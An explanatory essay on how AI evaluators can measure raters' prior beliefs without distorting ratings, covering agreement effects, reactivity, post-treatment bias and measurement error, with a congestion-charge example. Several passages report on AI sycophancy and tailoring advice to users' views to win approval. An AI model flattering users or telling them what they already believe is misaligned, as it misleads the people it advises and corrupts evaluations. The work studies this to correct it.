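# Measuring what raters believed beforehand without asking just before they rate

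## What a rater's prior is and why evaluators need it

In AI evaluation, a rater is a person who reads what an AI system has written and scores it. Developers use these scores to compare systems and to train them. For many tasks, someone can check the score against a fact, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. This is seldom possible for advice on policy or strategy. A city that introduces a congestion charge, for example, never learns how its traffic would have developed without one, and what it does learn comes years after the rating.

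A rater's *prior* is what the rater believed about the question before seeing the advice. Evaluators need it because people tend to score advice higher when it agrees with what they already believed, and without the prior, evaluators can't tell how much of a score comes from that agreement.

### How people rate advice without an outcome

Without an outcome to check, evaluators usually rely on a careful reading by someone qualified. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, took ten papers on Chinese social security, removed the policy recommendations and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones from the remaining text. Three experts ranked the human and AI versions for each paper. The researchers shuffled the order and condensed the human text into bullet points so that its format would not reveal its source. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first on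 nine of the ten papers.

These precautions hid who wrote each version, but the experts could still see what it recommended. An expert who already thought that delivery platforms should pay heavy fines for dodging social insurance could tell which list proposed such fines.

Rating scales have the same gap. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others who give advice at work to score replies to people struggling with self-discipline. The raters marked six statements on a 7-point scale, then ranked the replies for overall effectiveness and for likely long-term benefit. The long-term ranking is a forecast, and the study had no outcome data to confirm it.

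Consistency between raters does not rule out the influence of a prior either. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on business strategy, had three people score each of 500 consulting transcripts from 0 to 10 on a four-part rubric. Their scores were highly consistent (0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect). But three raters with the same prior would favor the same transcripts by about the same amount, so their scores would also be highly consistent.

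Expertise is also hard to rely on. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), three investors with MBA training ranked new ventures whose results later became known. The correlation between ranking and result ranged from 0.04 for one investor to 0.45 for another, and anything below about 0.31 was indistinguishable from chance. When the investors made their rankings, nobody could have known which of them to trust.

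So the evaluator has to rely on judgements by people who already have views. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Confirmation bias* about scalable oversight, the attempt to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The ideal judge would start with a neutral prior, but they think real judges are unlikely to.

### Evidence that raters reward agreement

Researchers call an AI system's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them *sycophancy*, and have suspected for some time that raters encourage it. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that the human preference data used in training can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful (recounted in Naveed and Fain, 2026, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*). Recent experiments have measured the size of the effect.

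The most useful study for policy advice is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 contested issues, including abortion and gun control. On each of four issues, participants stated their position, read one answer and rated their approval of it on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Some answers argued for only one side. People on the conservative side of an issue gave an average of 0.74 to answers that took their side and 0.47 to answers that took the other. People on the liberal side gave 0.75 and 0.48. Both gaps are 0.27, or slightly more than one point on the original scale.

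The symmetry is what makes this convincing. Had the conservative answers simply been better written, both groups would have preferred them.

Stray and colleagues also tested balanced answers, with a paragraph for each side, which scored 0.68 and 0.69. Answers on the rater's own side scored about 0.06 higher than balanced ones, and answers on the opposing side scored about 0.21 lower. Most of the gap between own-side and opposing-side answers therefore looks like a penalty for disagreement, with only a small bonus for agreement. However, participants stated their position just before rating, which may have changed their ratings.

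Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found somewhat smaller effects in another domain, personal conflicts. Across three experiments with 2,405 participants, replies that affirmed the person's conduct scored 0.46 to 0.90 points higher for quality on a 7-point scale than replies that disapproved of it, an increase of 9 to 15%. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They rated the affirming reply higher even though it was the worse advice by the community's standard.

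Raters may be responding to tone rather than agreement, since agreeable replies also tend to be warm. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in one experiment and found that a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to rated quality. In Naveed and Fain's study, 200 people discussed policy topics such as a four-day working week with a chatbot. The model scored 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, but 3.76 when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. That instruction may have changed the tone of the replies as well as how often they agreed, so the 0.65-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of either.

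Raters do not seem to notice that their priors affect their ratings. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Asking raters whether an answer was biased therefore does not solve the problem, because their replies also depend on their priors.

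Some evidence points the other way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment in which people facing a dilemma chose one of three AI advisers to consult. The largest share, 40%, chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite of the decision their values favoured. Another 31% and 29% chose the other two advisers, which both recommended the favoured decision. People may well want to hear a different view when they choose whom to consult, but the evidence suggests that they tend to favour answers they agree with when they score ones they have already read.

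### The rating model and the congestion-charge example

*Agreement* is 1 if the advice takes the side the rater already favoured and 0 if it does not. The *agreement effect* is the number of rating points that agreement adds to a memo of given quality. With these two terms a rating breaks down as follows:

rating = quality of the memo + agreement effect × agreement + noise

Noise covers whatever else moves a score, such as a strict rater or a hasty reading.

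In a hypothetical example, a city is considering a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy times. Memo X recommends the charge and memo Y recommends against it. The memos are equally good, and a rater with no stake in the question would give each a 4 on a 7-point scale. But 65% of the raters already support the charge, and raters give a memo 1 extra point when they agree with its recommendation.

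| | Memo X (for the charge) | Memo Y (against it) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 65% of raters | 5 | 4 |
| Opponents, 35% of raters | 4 | 5 |
| Average of all raters | 4.65 | 4.35 |
| Average after correction | 4.00 | 4.00 |

X scores 0.30 points higher than Y even though they are equal in quality. This false gap equals the agreement effect multiplied by the difference between the two camps' shares of the panel, here 1 × (0.65 − 0.35). It would be 0.60 if 80% of raters supported the charge, and zero if the panel were evenly split.

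Hiring more raters makes things worse in one respect. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With 100 ratings per memo, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, and a careful evaluator would hesitate to declare a winner. With 1,000 ratings per memo, it falls to about 0.06 while the gap stays at 0.30, so the evaluator becomes confident that X is the better memo.

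If evaluators know every rater's prior exactly, they can separate quality from agreement. Among supporters, X's lead over Y equals the true quality difference plus the agreement effect. Among opponents, it equals the quality difference minus the agreement effect. The quality difference is therefore half the sum of the two leads, and the agreement effect is half of what remains after subtracting the opponents' lead from the supporters'. In the example the leads are +1 and −1, so the quality difference is 0 and the agreement effect is 1. Taking 1 point off every rating where the memo matched the rater's prior turns the 5s in the table into 4s and removes the whole gap.

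The same arithmetic works on the one-sided answers from Stray and colleagues. The leads are +0.27 and −0.27, so there is no difference in quality and the agreement effect is 0.27 of the scale. On a 7-point scale, that would be about 1.6 points. The 1 point in the example is between this figure and the 0.46 to 0.90 from Cheng and colleagues.

Priors matter more with *tailored advice*, where the recommendation depends on what the adviser knows of the individual's views. An adviser that sent memo X to supporters and memo Y to opponents would get the full point for agreement from everyone and average 5.00, more than either honest memo. But an evaluator who only wants to compare two memos that both recommend the charge doesn't need priors if raters are assigned to memos at random, because agreement then raises both averages equally.

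Subtracting the agreement effect discards some of the knowledge in raters' priors, which is a reasonable objection to the correction. Perhaps 65% of raters support the charge because it is a good idea, in which case X deserves some credit for recommending it. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people judging whether claims about COVID-19 were true got a little over 60% of them right before any AI system had argued the matter, which is better than chance. But an evaluator can learn what raters think of congestion charges from a poll. The memo ratings are meant to measure how well each memo makes its case, which a poll cannot do, and credit for agreement distorts that measurement.

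### Which belief counts as the prior

The prior in the model concerns the specific question. A rater's party or ideology, which evaluators often have on file, can be a poor substitute because a general outlook can differ a good deal from views on a particular issue. Stray and colleagues found that positions on labour unions and on the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal–conservative divide among their participants, and many individuals took the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others.

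Rahman and colleagues found something similar with COVID-19. They used surveys to recruit 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics, then asked them to judge specific claims. Before the debates between AI systems began, the mainstream group was right 64% of the time and the sceptics 62%. If the sceptics had consistently given the opposite answer to the mainstream group, they would have scored nearer 36%. Knowing that someone was a sceptic was therefore much less useful for predicting their verdict on a specific claim, such as one about home-made cloth masks, than one might expect.

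A prior also has a direction, which is the side the person favours, and a confidence, which is how sure they are of it. Rahman and colleagues recorded the two separately, as a true-or-false verdict and a number from 0 to 100. Confidence can change while direction stays the same. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants kept their side but held it more strongly in 28.7% of cases after reading an AI answer that agreed with them, and in another 9.0% they kept it but held it less strongly after an answer that disagreed. Recording only the side would have missed all of these changes.

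Agreement as defined above uses only the direction of a rater's belief, which can cause errors even when the evaluator knows every rater's direction. Suppose the 65% who support the charge are lukewarm, so agreement adds only 0.5 points to their ratings, while the 35% who oppose it are fervent, so agreement adds 1.5. Memo X gains 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325 points on average and memo Y gains 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.525, so the minority's memo wins by 0.20. The standard correction estimates a single agreement effect of 1, subtracts 0.65 points from X's average and 0.35 from Y's, and so widens Y's false lead to 0.50. An evaluator who suspects that one camp cares much more than the other should also measure confidence. For simplicity, the running example assumes the same agreement effect for everybody.

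### Ways to learn the prior

The obvious method is to ask the rater for the prior in the rating session, just before showing the advice. The drawback of this *direct question* is *reactivity*, a change in a person's judgement caused by answering a question about it.

Evaluators can measure a rater's prior without asking for it just before the rating. They can ask in a separate session, far enough from the rating that the answer is no longer fresh. If raters have a record of votes or earlier ratings, a statistical model can infer the prior from it, or from comments and posts they have written. A *proxy rater*, a person similar to the rater, can state a prior instead. Evaluators can also question only some of the raters and use their answers to estimate the priors of the rest. All of these methods except the separate session replace the rater's own answer with an estimate, and errors in that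 estimate carry over into the corrected ratings.

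## What happens when the prior is asked for just before or just after the rating

A direct question, such as the one Stray and colleagues asked, is easy to ask and is about exactly the belief the evaluator needs. But asking it just before the rating can change the rating, a problem known as reactivity. Asking at the end of the session avoids this, but by then the advice may have changed the rater's mind.

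To judge how much asking for a prior distorts ratings, researchers need to compare them with *unprompted ratings*, which come from people who have not first stated a prior.

### How a question can change the rating

Most research on reactivity comes from persuasion experiments, where people state their opinion of a policy, read an argument and state their opinion again, so that researchers can measure how far the argument moved them. In a rating session, the second question is about the memo instead of the policy, so the same mechanism can have a different result. The experiments described below measured other things, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference from how each mechanism works.

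| Mechanism | Measured persuasion | Agreement effect in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the stated view | Smaller | Larger |
| Anchoring on the stated view | Smaller | Slightly larger |
| Invitation to revise | Larger | Smaller |
| Attention drawn to the topic | Either | Probably larger |
| Guessing the study's purpose | Probably larger | Probably smaller |

Commitment comes from the wish to appear consistent. A rater who has just said they support the congestion charge would find it awkward to praise memo Y, which argues against it, and can avoid this by finding fault with the memo.

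People also anchor on their first answer, treating it as a starting point and moving too little from it even when they have no reason to defend it. This effect should be strongest when both answers are on the same scale, such as two estimates of one quantity. A score from 1 to 7 for a memo is on a different scale from an opinion about a congestion charge, so anchoring probably matters less for ratings.

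Asking for the prior can also have the opposite effect, by inviting people to revise their views. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, suggest that people asked the same question again after reading new information may take it as a request to update. Some may also assume that a survey would not ask the same thing twice, and so say how they feel about the argument instead of the policy. In a rating session, a supporter of the charge who feels encouraged to keep an open mind would probably rate memo Y more favorably. But the encouragement is weaker there, because raters don't answer the same question twice.

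A question also draws attention to its topic. A supporter who has just thought about traffic and clean air will have those reasons in mind while reading, and will notice sooner that memo Y ignores them. McDonald and Hanmer point out that a respondent who had no opinion may develop a preference when asked. That rater then agrees or disagrees with the memo because of a view that wouldn't have affected the rating without the question.

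Finally, raters may guess what the study is for and change their answers as a result, which researchers call a *demand effect*. Someone who states a position and then rates a memo on the same subject could easily suspect that the evaluator is looking for bias, and give memo Y an extra point to seem fair. However, the evidence for demand effects in surveys is limited, as McDonald and Hanmer acknowledge.

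### Experiments on persuasion

McDonald and Hanmer found the largest distortion. In each of two experiments, they randomly divided about 2,000 Americans into groups. Some people read one argument about a policy and then gave their opinion of it. A control group gave an opinion without reading anything. The rest gave an opinion first, then read two arguments in random order and answered the same question again after each.

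One experiment measured support for letting the US government negotiate drug prices, which started at around 95%. An argument that negotiation could limit access to new drugs cut support by 23 percentage points, to 72%, among people who answered only once, and by 51 points, to 42%, among those who had already given an opinion. A pollster who asked the question twice would have concluded that most Americans turn against the policy once they hear this argument.

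The other experiment, on statehood for Washington, D.C., produced smaller differences in the same direction. An argument about corrupt local officials lowered support by 2.2 points without a first question and by 9.2 points with one. An argument about residents paying federal taxes raised support by 5.6 points without a first question and by 9.5 points with one. Neither difference between the designs was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and p = 0.31), so the evidence for a large distortion comes mainly from one argument about drug prices.

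That case fits the idea that repeating the question invites people to revise their answers. In the repeated design, people who called themselves strongly liberal or strongly conservative moved by less than 40 points on drug prices, while people with milder ideologies moved by 50 to 60. People who answered only once showed no such pattern. So the repeated question seems to have most influenced people who were less sure of their politics.

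Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, had reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They ran six survey experiments, each in two or more designs, and found that asking for an opinion beforehand tended to give the same results as asking only afterwards. They put the two questions at opposite ends of the survey. In their experiment on genetically modified food, 40.5% of people gave a different answer the second time, which suggests that many either did not remember their first answer or felt free to change it.

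But failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, demonstrated this with the first of those six experiments, in which 453 people answered questions about spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, on a three-point scale. The wording changed support by about 0.28 points, and the standard test found no sign that the first question had affected answers to the second. Liu and Zhang then deliberately distorted the data by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answer of everyone who had seen "welfare" first. This reduced the estimated effect of the wording by more than a third, to about 0.18 points, but the test still did not detect the distortion.

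A larger study, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, did find an effect. In it, 13,163 American adults from three survey panels each took part in six short experiments, four of which came from Clifford and colleagues. For two of the six, chosen at random for each person, participants gave their opinion only after reading the material. For the rest, they also gave it beforehand.

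Six experiments in each of three panels gave 18 comparisons, and asking first made the measured effect smaller in 16 of them. The average reduction was 20.0% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In the panel that recruits its members by random sampling, for example, people who learned that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget became more favorable to it, by 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they answered once and by 0.065 when they had also answered beforehand.

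In three of the experiments, the ones most relevant here, participants gave an opinion, received a message that differed between groups, and then gave their opinion again. The average reduction in these was 21%. The other three experiments compared two wordings of a question, and their 15% reduction was not significant on its own. The published successor to this paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, also reports a consistent reduction.

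Jordan and colleagues expected a longer gap between the two questions to help, because people would forget their first answer. They varied the gap from nothing to about 20 short survey items. Instead, each extra item reduced the measured effect by a further 1.2 to 1.4% of its average size. The spacing itself may not be the cause, because much of the material in between consisted of other experiments with the same before-and-after questions, and people may have begun to notice the pattern. Still, adding a few minutes of other questions did not solve the problem. Most of these surveys took 5 to 10 minutes, so the result does not apply to gaps of days or weeks.

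After the message experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked participants whether their opinion had changed since the start of the survey. Asking first reduced the measured effect by 54% among people who described their own change correctly and by only 2% among the rest, which suggests that people who remember their first answer may stick to it. Jordan and colleagues are rightly careful about this result, because anyone whose answer stayed the same can be correct just by reporting no change. The correct group therefore contains many people whom the message did not move, which alone would produce some of the difference.

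### Experiments on taking advice

Psychologists who study advice have looked at a different outcome, how people use an adviser's estimate of a quantity. In *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015), some participants made their own estimate before they saw the advice, and others saw the advice first. The advice was representative, meaning close to the median of the estimates people make without advice.

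In all five studies, people who had made no first estimate adjusted away from the advice, so fewer of them ended up close to it. One study traced this to lower confidence in the advice. In another, these people were more likely to evaluate the advice unfavorably and to look for further information. Himmelstein and Budescu also found that asking for a first estimate changes how people take advice.

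The unfavorable evaluations are the most interesting to an evaluator because they suggest that a direct question can make people more generous to advice. Being more generous to all advice does no harm when the evaluator only compares memos, because it raises the scores of X and Y alike. But if people were more generous mainly to advice close to what they had just written down, the agreement effect would increase.

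*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2011) gives some reason to think that asking people for their prior belief matters less than their having one. Students estimated the calories in 20 foods with the help of other people's estimates. In one study, 34 students wrote down their own estimates before seeing those estimates, and their final answers were off by 76.2 calories on average. In a second study, 45 students saw the estimates without writing anything down first, and their answers were off by 76.0 calories on average.

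Both studies also included students who saw a letter instead of the food's name, so they could not have an opinion about it. They were off by only about 66 calories, because they weighted all the estimates more equally. Knowing the food evidently led students to favor their own view over the advice, whether or not they had been asked for it beforehand. But the two groups of 34 and 45 come from separate studies, and with groups this small, a moderate effect of asking could easily go unnoticed.

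### Why the results differ, and which tasks resemble rating

Spacing does not explain the conflict between the persuasion experiments well, even though McDonald and Hanmer repeated their question immediately and Clifford and colleagues kept the two apart. Jordan and colleagues also included questions repeated with nothing in between, and these showed slightly less reduction than the rest, with no sign of a reversal.

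The format is a more plausible explanation. McDonald and Hanmer asked people the same question three times, the second and third times straight after a new argument, which is close to telling them to reconsider. They also deliberately picked issues on which few people had firm opinions. In the other studies, participants typically saw one message on each topic. I expect people's commitment to their first answer to outweigh the invitation to reconsider when the second question looks like an ordinary survey item, and the reverse when the survey visibly presents arguments in response to the first answer.

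None of these tasks is exactly like rating advice. The persuasion experiments used policy arguments much like a memo, but measured opinions of the policy. Rader and colleagues measured evaluations of advice, but the advice was a number with no argument attached. Commitment seems the mechanism most likely to apply to rating advice, because a low opinion of the charge can conflict with a high score for memo X just as it can conflict with a different opinion of the charge given later. If so, asking raters directly for their prior opinion makes the agreement effect larger, and the gap that Stray and colleagues measured may be somewhat larger than the gap in unprompted ratings.

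Reassuringly, Sheagley and Clifford also reported in 2025 that several experiments gave similar results whether researchers measured people's characteristics just before the experiment or in an earlier survey. These experiments were closer to a rating session in one respect, since the early question and the final one were about different things.

### When reactivity spoils the correction

A direct question can change the agreement effect without distorting the comparison of memos. Suppose it raises the effect from 1 point to 1.2 for everybody. Supporters of the charge then prefer memo X by 1.2 points, and opponents prefer memo Y by 1.2. X's average lead over Y across the two groups is still zero, which is the true difference in quality. The evaluator estimates the agreement effect from the same ratings and so subtracts 1.2 points where it applies.

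Asking for the prior biases the comparison when the two camps react differently. Suppose stating a position raises the agreement effect to 1.4 among supporters but leaves it at 1 among opponents. The leads are then +1.4 and −1.0, and half their sum is +0.2, so Memo X looks 0.2 points better although the memos are equally good. This could easily happen if one camp holds its view less firmly, since people with milder ideologies moved much more in the drug-price experiment.

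It also matters if the evaluator wants to correct unprompted ratings with an agreement effect estimated from people who stated a prior first. The 20% from Jordan and colleagues gives a rough sense of scale, although it refers to persuasion. An evaluator whose estimate is 20% too high or too low subtracts 1.2 or 0.8 points instead of 1. Either way, a false gap of 0.06 points remains between the memos, a fifth of the original 0.30. But if asking the question first multiplied the agreement effect by 2.2, as it did the effect of the drug-price argument, the correction would put memo Y ahead by 0.36 points, a larger error than the 0.30 gap without any correction.

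Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking first in most survey experiments, because it roughly halved the standard error. In their simulation of a modest effect with about 400 participants, the estimate was off by 0.052 on average when participants were asked first and by 0.079 when they weren't. With about 1,600 participants, the two designs were equally accurate. Evaluators will probably see a smaller benefit, because the gain in precision comes from asking the same question twice. A person's opinion of a congestion charge predicts their score for a memo less well than it predicts their opinion of the charge ten minutes later.

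### Asking after the rating

Asking raters for their prior at the end of the session cannot change ratings they have already given, but the advice can change their answer. Sorting people by something the experiment may have altered leads to *post-treatment bias*.

Suppose that 100 people rate memo X, which supports the charge, and another 100 rate memo Y, which opposes it. Each group contains 65 supporters of the charge and 35 opponents. The memos are equally good, and the agreement effect is 1 point. Each memo also persuades a fifth of the people who disagreed with it, but only after they have rated it 4. Afterwards, 7 opponents who read memo X report that they support the charge, and 13 supporters who read memo Y report that they oppose it.

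| | Report supporting the charge | Report opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Memo X | 72 people, average 4.90 | 28 people, average 4.00 |
| Memo Y | 52 people, average 4.00 | 48 people, average 4.73 |

The leads are now +0.90 and −0.73. The usual calculation gives an agreement effect of 0.82 instead of 1 and makes memo X look 0.09 points better. Converts have diluted the groups that appear to agree with each memo.

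The error can also go the other way. Suppose there is no agreement effect, and both camps give both memos an average of 4, with some individual scores of 5. Each memo again persuades a fifth of those who disagreed with it, but this time the converts are people who gave it a 5. That is quite plausible, since a memo that impresses someone is more likely to persuade them.

| | Report supporting the charge | Report opposing it |
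|---|---|---|
| Memo X | 72 people, average 4.10 | 28 people, average 3.75 |
| Memo Y | 52 people, average 3.75 | 48 people, average 4.27 |

The evaluator would find an agreement effect of 0.43 points where none exists and conclude that memo Y is better by 0.09. In practice, the raters will include both kinds of convert, and the evaluator cannot tell from the ratings which is more common.

Persuading a fifth of the other side would be a large effect for one memo, but it is possible. Among people who answered only once, the arguments McDonald and Hanmer tested moved overall support by about 2, 6 and 23 points. The rating can also influence the answer, which is the commitment effect in reverse. Someone who has just given memo X a 6 may feel some pressure to report that they support the charge.

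Jordan and colleagues provide good evidence against asking raters at the end what they thought before they read the memo. In their message experiments, about 30% of participants gave a different opinion after reading the message. These are the people whose earlier views an evaluator most needs them to remember, but only 39% of them correctly described how they had changed. Half reported no change, and 11% reported a change in the opposite direction, even though all of this took place within a single short survey.

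### What each order of questions leaves open

Nobody can collect the ideal data set, which would contain an unprompted rating and a prior stated before the advice, both from the same person in the same session. Once someone has stated a prior, their rating is no longer unprompted. Evaluators who use a single session can therefore calculate only *bounds* on the agreement effect, meaning the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the assumptions they choose.

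The calculation is simplest if raters only approve or disapprove of a memo. Suppose the evaluator asks for priors first, and 70% of supporters approve of memo X while 40% approve of memo Y, with the figures reversed for opponents. Memo X's lead over memo Y is +30 percentage points among supporters and −30 among opponents, so the agreement effect is 30 points.

Without any assumption about how asking for the prior affects ratings, the agreement effect in unprompted ratings could be anywhere from −100 to +100 points, since the question might in principle have reversed everybody's verdict. Assuming that the question moves people in only one direction, for instance from disapproval to approval, narrows the range, but it still always includes zero.

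A limit on the number of people affected helps much more. If the question turned at most 10% of each camp towards approving of each memo, every approval rate is too high by between 0 and 10 points. Each lead, the agreement effect and the difference in quality are then off by at most 10 points, so the agreement effect must lie between 20 and 40. If the question can push people in both directions, the margins double.

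Asking for the prior after the rating does not affect the ratings, but it leaves the evaluator unsure which side each rater was on beforehand. Without further assumptions, the range for the agreement effect is at least as wide as −50 to +50 points. The evaluator can narrow it by assuming that reading moves people's reported position in only one direction and that a neutral text does not move it at all. These assumptions are reasonable when one group reads an argument and the other reads something bland, but not when the groups read memos X and Y, which pull people in opposite directions. In that case, the evaluator could add a third group that reads a plain description of the charge, or assume a limit on the share of people whose reported position changed.

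A survey experiment by Horowitz and Klaus in Kenya's Rift Valley shows how much such limits matter. They tested whether a campaign speech about land rights wins more votes among people who feel insecure about their own land. They asked randomly chosen participants about that insecurity before the speech and the rest after it. The simple estimates suggested that the speech was 25 to 50 points more effective among insecure people. For participants asked after the speech, the bounds on this difference include zero if the timing might have changed more than 7% of people's answers. For those asked before it, the bounds reach zero only if the question might have affected about 20% of people's votes, assuming it pushed everyone the same way. These figures ignore sampling error, so both conclusions are even less certain.

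An evaluator can ask a random half of the panel for their priors just before the rating and the other half just after. The early answers show how many supporters there are, and the people asked late provide unprompted ratings. The evaluator can also check whether average ratings or reported priors differ between the halves. Random placement cannot establish the direction of the agreement effect without some of the assumptions above, but it makes a good pilot study because it shows whether asking early or asking late causes more problems.

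### Testing for reactivity with four groups

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a direct test for reactivity, now known as the Solomon four-group design. Two groups answer a question beforehand and two do not. One group in each pair receives the treatment, and all four take the same final measurement. If the treatment's effect differs between the pairs, the early question has changed it.

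People who receive no advice have nothing to rate, so an evaluator has to adapt the design by giving one group in each pair memo X and the other memo Y. In the running example, 65% are supporters and a direct question raises the agreement effect from 1 to 1.2 points, which would give the following averages.

| | Memo X | Memo Y | Lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a prior first | 4.78 | 4.42 | 0.36 |
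| No first question | 4.65 | 4.35 | 0.30 |

The leads differ by only 0.06 points. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3, as before, detecting this difference with 80% probability would take about 15,000 ratings in each of the four groups. The evaluator doesn't know the priors of people who didn't answer a first question, so a change in the agreement effect is visible only to the extent that one camp outnumbers the other. In an evenly split panel, the difference would be zero and no number of ratings would reveal the change.

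The overall average also rises in this example, from 4.50 to 4.60, and this change is easier to detect. But the average would rise just as much if stating a view merely made people more generous to all advice, which the results of Rader and colleagues suggest may happen.

Recruiting people whose side is already known works better. Among supporters only, memo X would lead by 1.2 points if raters were asked a question first and by 1.0 if they were not, and about 1,300 ratings per group would be enough. An evaluator could find such people through a campaign group or an old petition, but they would have unusually firm views and might react less to a question than people with weaker views.

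Evaluators should be wary of treating the question as harmless because a test like this found nothing. Liu and Zhang studied this practice in experiments where each person answers twice. They proved that, under mild conditions, the test for a carry-over from the first answer has less power than the test for the treatment effect, and that researchers who rely on it typically get confidence intervals that are too narrow. They recommend explaining why the distortion should be small and reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

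For memo ratings, uneven reactivity shifts the estimated quality difference by half the gap between the two camps' agreement effects. If memo X leads by 0.5 points after correction, the direct question could account for the whole lead only if it had raised the agreement effect by one point more among supporters than among opponents.

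## How errors in the measured prior carry over into corrected ratings

Indirect measures leave the ratings undisturbed, but they mismeasure some raters' priors. The effect on corrected ratings depends on both the size of the errors and what they are related to. Random noise in the measured priors leaves part of the false gap between two memos' ratings in place. Using a group's average prior can remove the whole gap, even though the average is inaccurate for almost every individual, but it fails when an adviser tailors advice to each person.

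### Random noise in the measure

Suppose the evaluator has a score for each rater's prior, on which supporters of the congestion charge should get 1 and opponents 0. The score has *classical error* if it equals the true value plus noise that averages zero and is unrelated to both the true value and the rating. One supporter might score 1.4 and another 0.6. A rater's measured agreement with memo X is the score, and their measured agreement with memo Y is 1 minus the score.

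The *reliability* of the score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences in priors:

reliability = variance of true priors / (variance of true priors + variance of noise)

With 65% supporters, the variance of true priors is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.39 has a variance of about 0.152, so the reliability is 0.6.

The evaluator estimates the agreement effect by regression, which finds how many rating points go with one extra unit of measured agreement among people who read the same memo. Noise spreads the scores out more widely than the priors themselves, but the ratings of supporters and opponents still differ by only 1 point. Each unit of score therefore seems to be worth less than a point. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) derive the size of this shrinkage, known as *attenuation*, in course notes based on their textbook. The slope of a regression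 is the covariance of ratings and scores divided by the variance of the scores. Noise leaves the covariance unchanged and increases the variance, so

estimated agreement effect = reliability × true agreement effect

At a reliability of 0.6, the evaluator finds an effect of 0.6 points instead of 1. Average measured agreement is still 0.65 for memo X and 0.35 for memo Y, because the noise averages out. The correction therefore reduces X's lead by 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 points, leaving 0.12.

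| Reliability | Estimated agreement effect | Gap removed | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

These figures may not hold for a measure that only labels each rater a supporter or an opponent. A mislabelled supporter can only score too low, so the error is related to the true value, and each labelled group contains both supporters and opponents. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows this for inferred race.

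As with the original gap, collecting more ratings only makes the evaluator more confident in the gap that remains after correction. A false lead of 0.12 would be statistically significant about half the time with 1,000 ratings per memo, and almost always with 10,000. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Their simulation controlled for how hot people said it felt, a measure with a reliability of 0.4. With 120 observations, ice-cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 runs.

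Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false results were most common at moderate reliability, which seems to imply that a mediocre measure can be worse than a very poor one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to the assumption that the control and the variable of interest are equally unreliable. When the variable of interest has no error, the bias falls steadily as the control improves. This case applies to evaluators because they know exactly which memo each rater read. If the error is classical, even a poor measure of the prior removes some of the gap on average.

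A noisy score can also help show whether a comparison needs correcting. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) recommends using a noisy variable as the outcome in a test instead of as a control, because noise does less damage there. For the memos, this means comparing the average measured agreement of X's readers with that of Y's. The expected difference is 0.30 however noisy the scores are.

### Group averages and predictions

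Now suppose all the evaluator knows about each rater is where they live. Half live in the city centre, where a poll found 80% support for the charge, and half in the suburbs, where it found 50%. The evaluator assigns a prior of 0.8 to everyone in the centre and 0.5 to everyone in the suburbs.

| | Assigned support | Average rating of memo X | Average rating of memo Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
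| Suburbs | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Assigned support is 0.3 higher in the centre than in the suburbs, and the average rating of memo X is 0.3 points higher. The estimated agreement effect is therefore 1, which is correct, and the estimate from memo Y is the same. Average assigned agreement is 0.65 for X and 0.35 for Y, so the correction removes the whole gap of 0.30.

The difference between a person's prior and the value assigned to them is *Berkson error*. In classical error, the score is the truth plus noise, whereas in Berkson error the truth is the assigned value plus a deviation unrelated to that value. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) explains that a measure with classical error varies more than the truth, and one with Berkson error varies less. Here the noisy scores have a variance of 0.38, the true priors 0.23 and the district averages 0.02.

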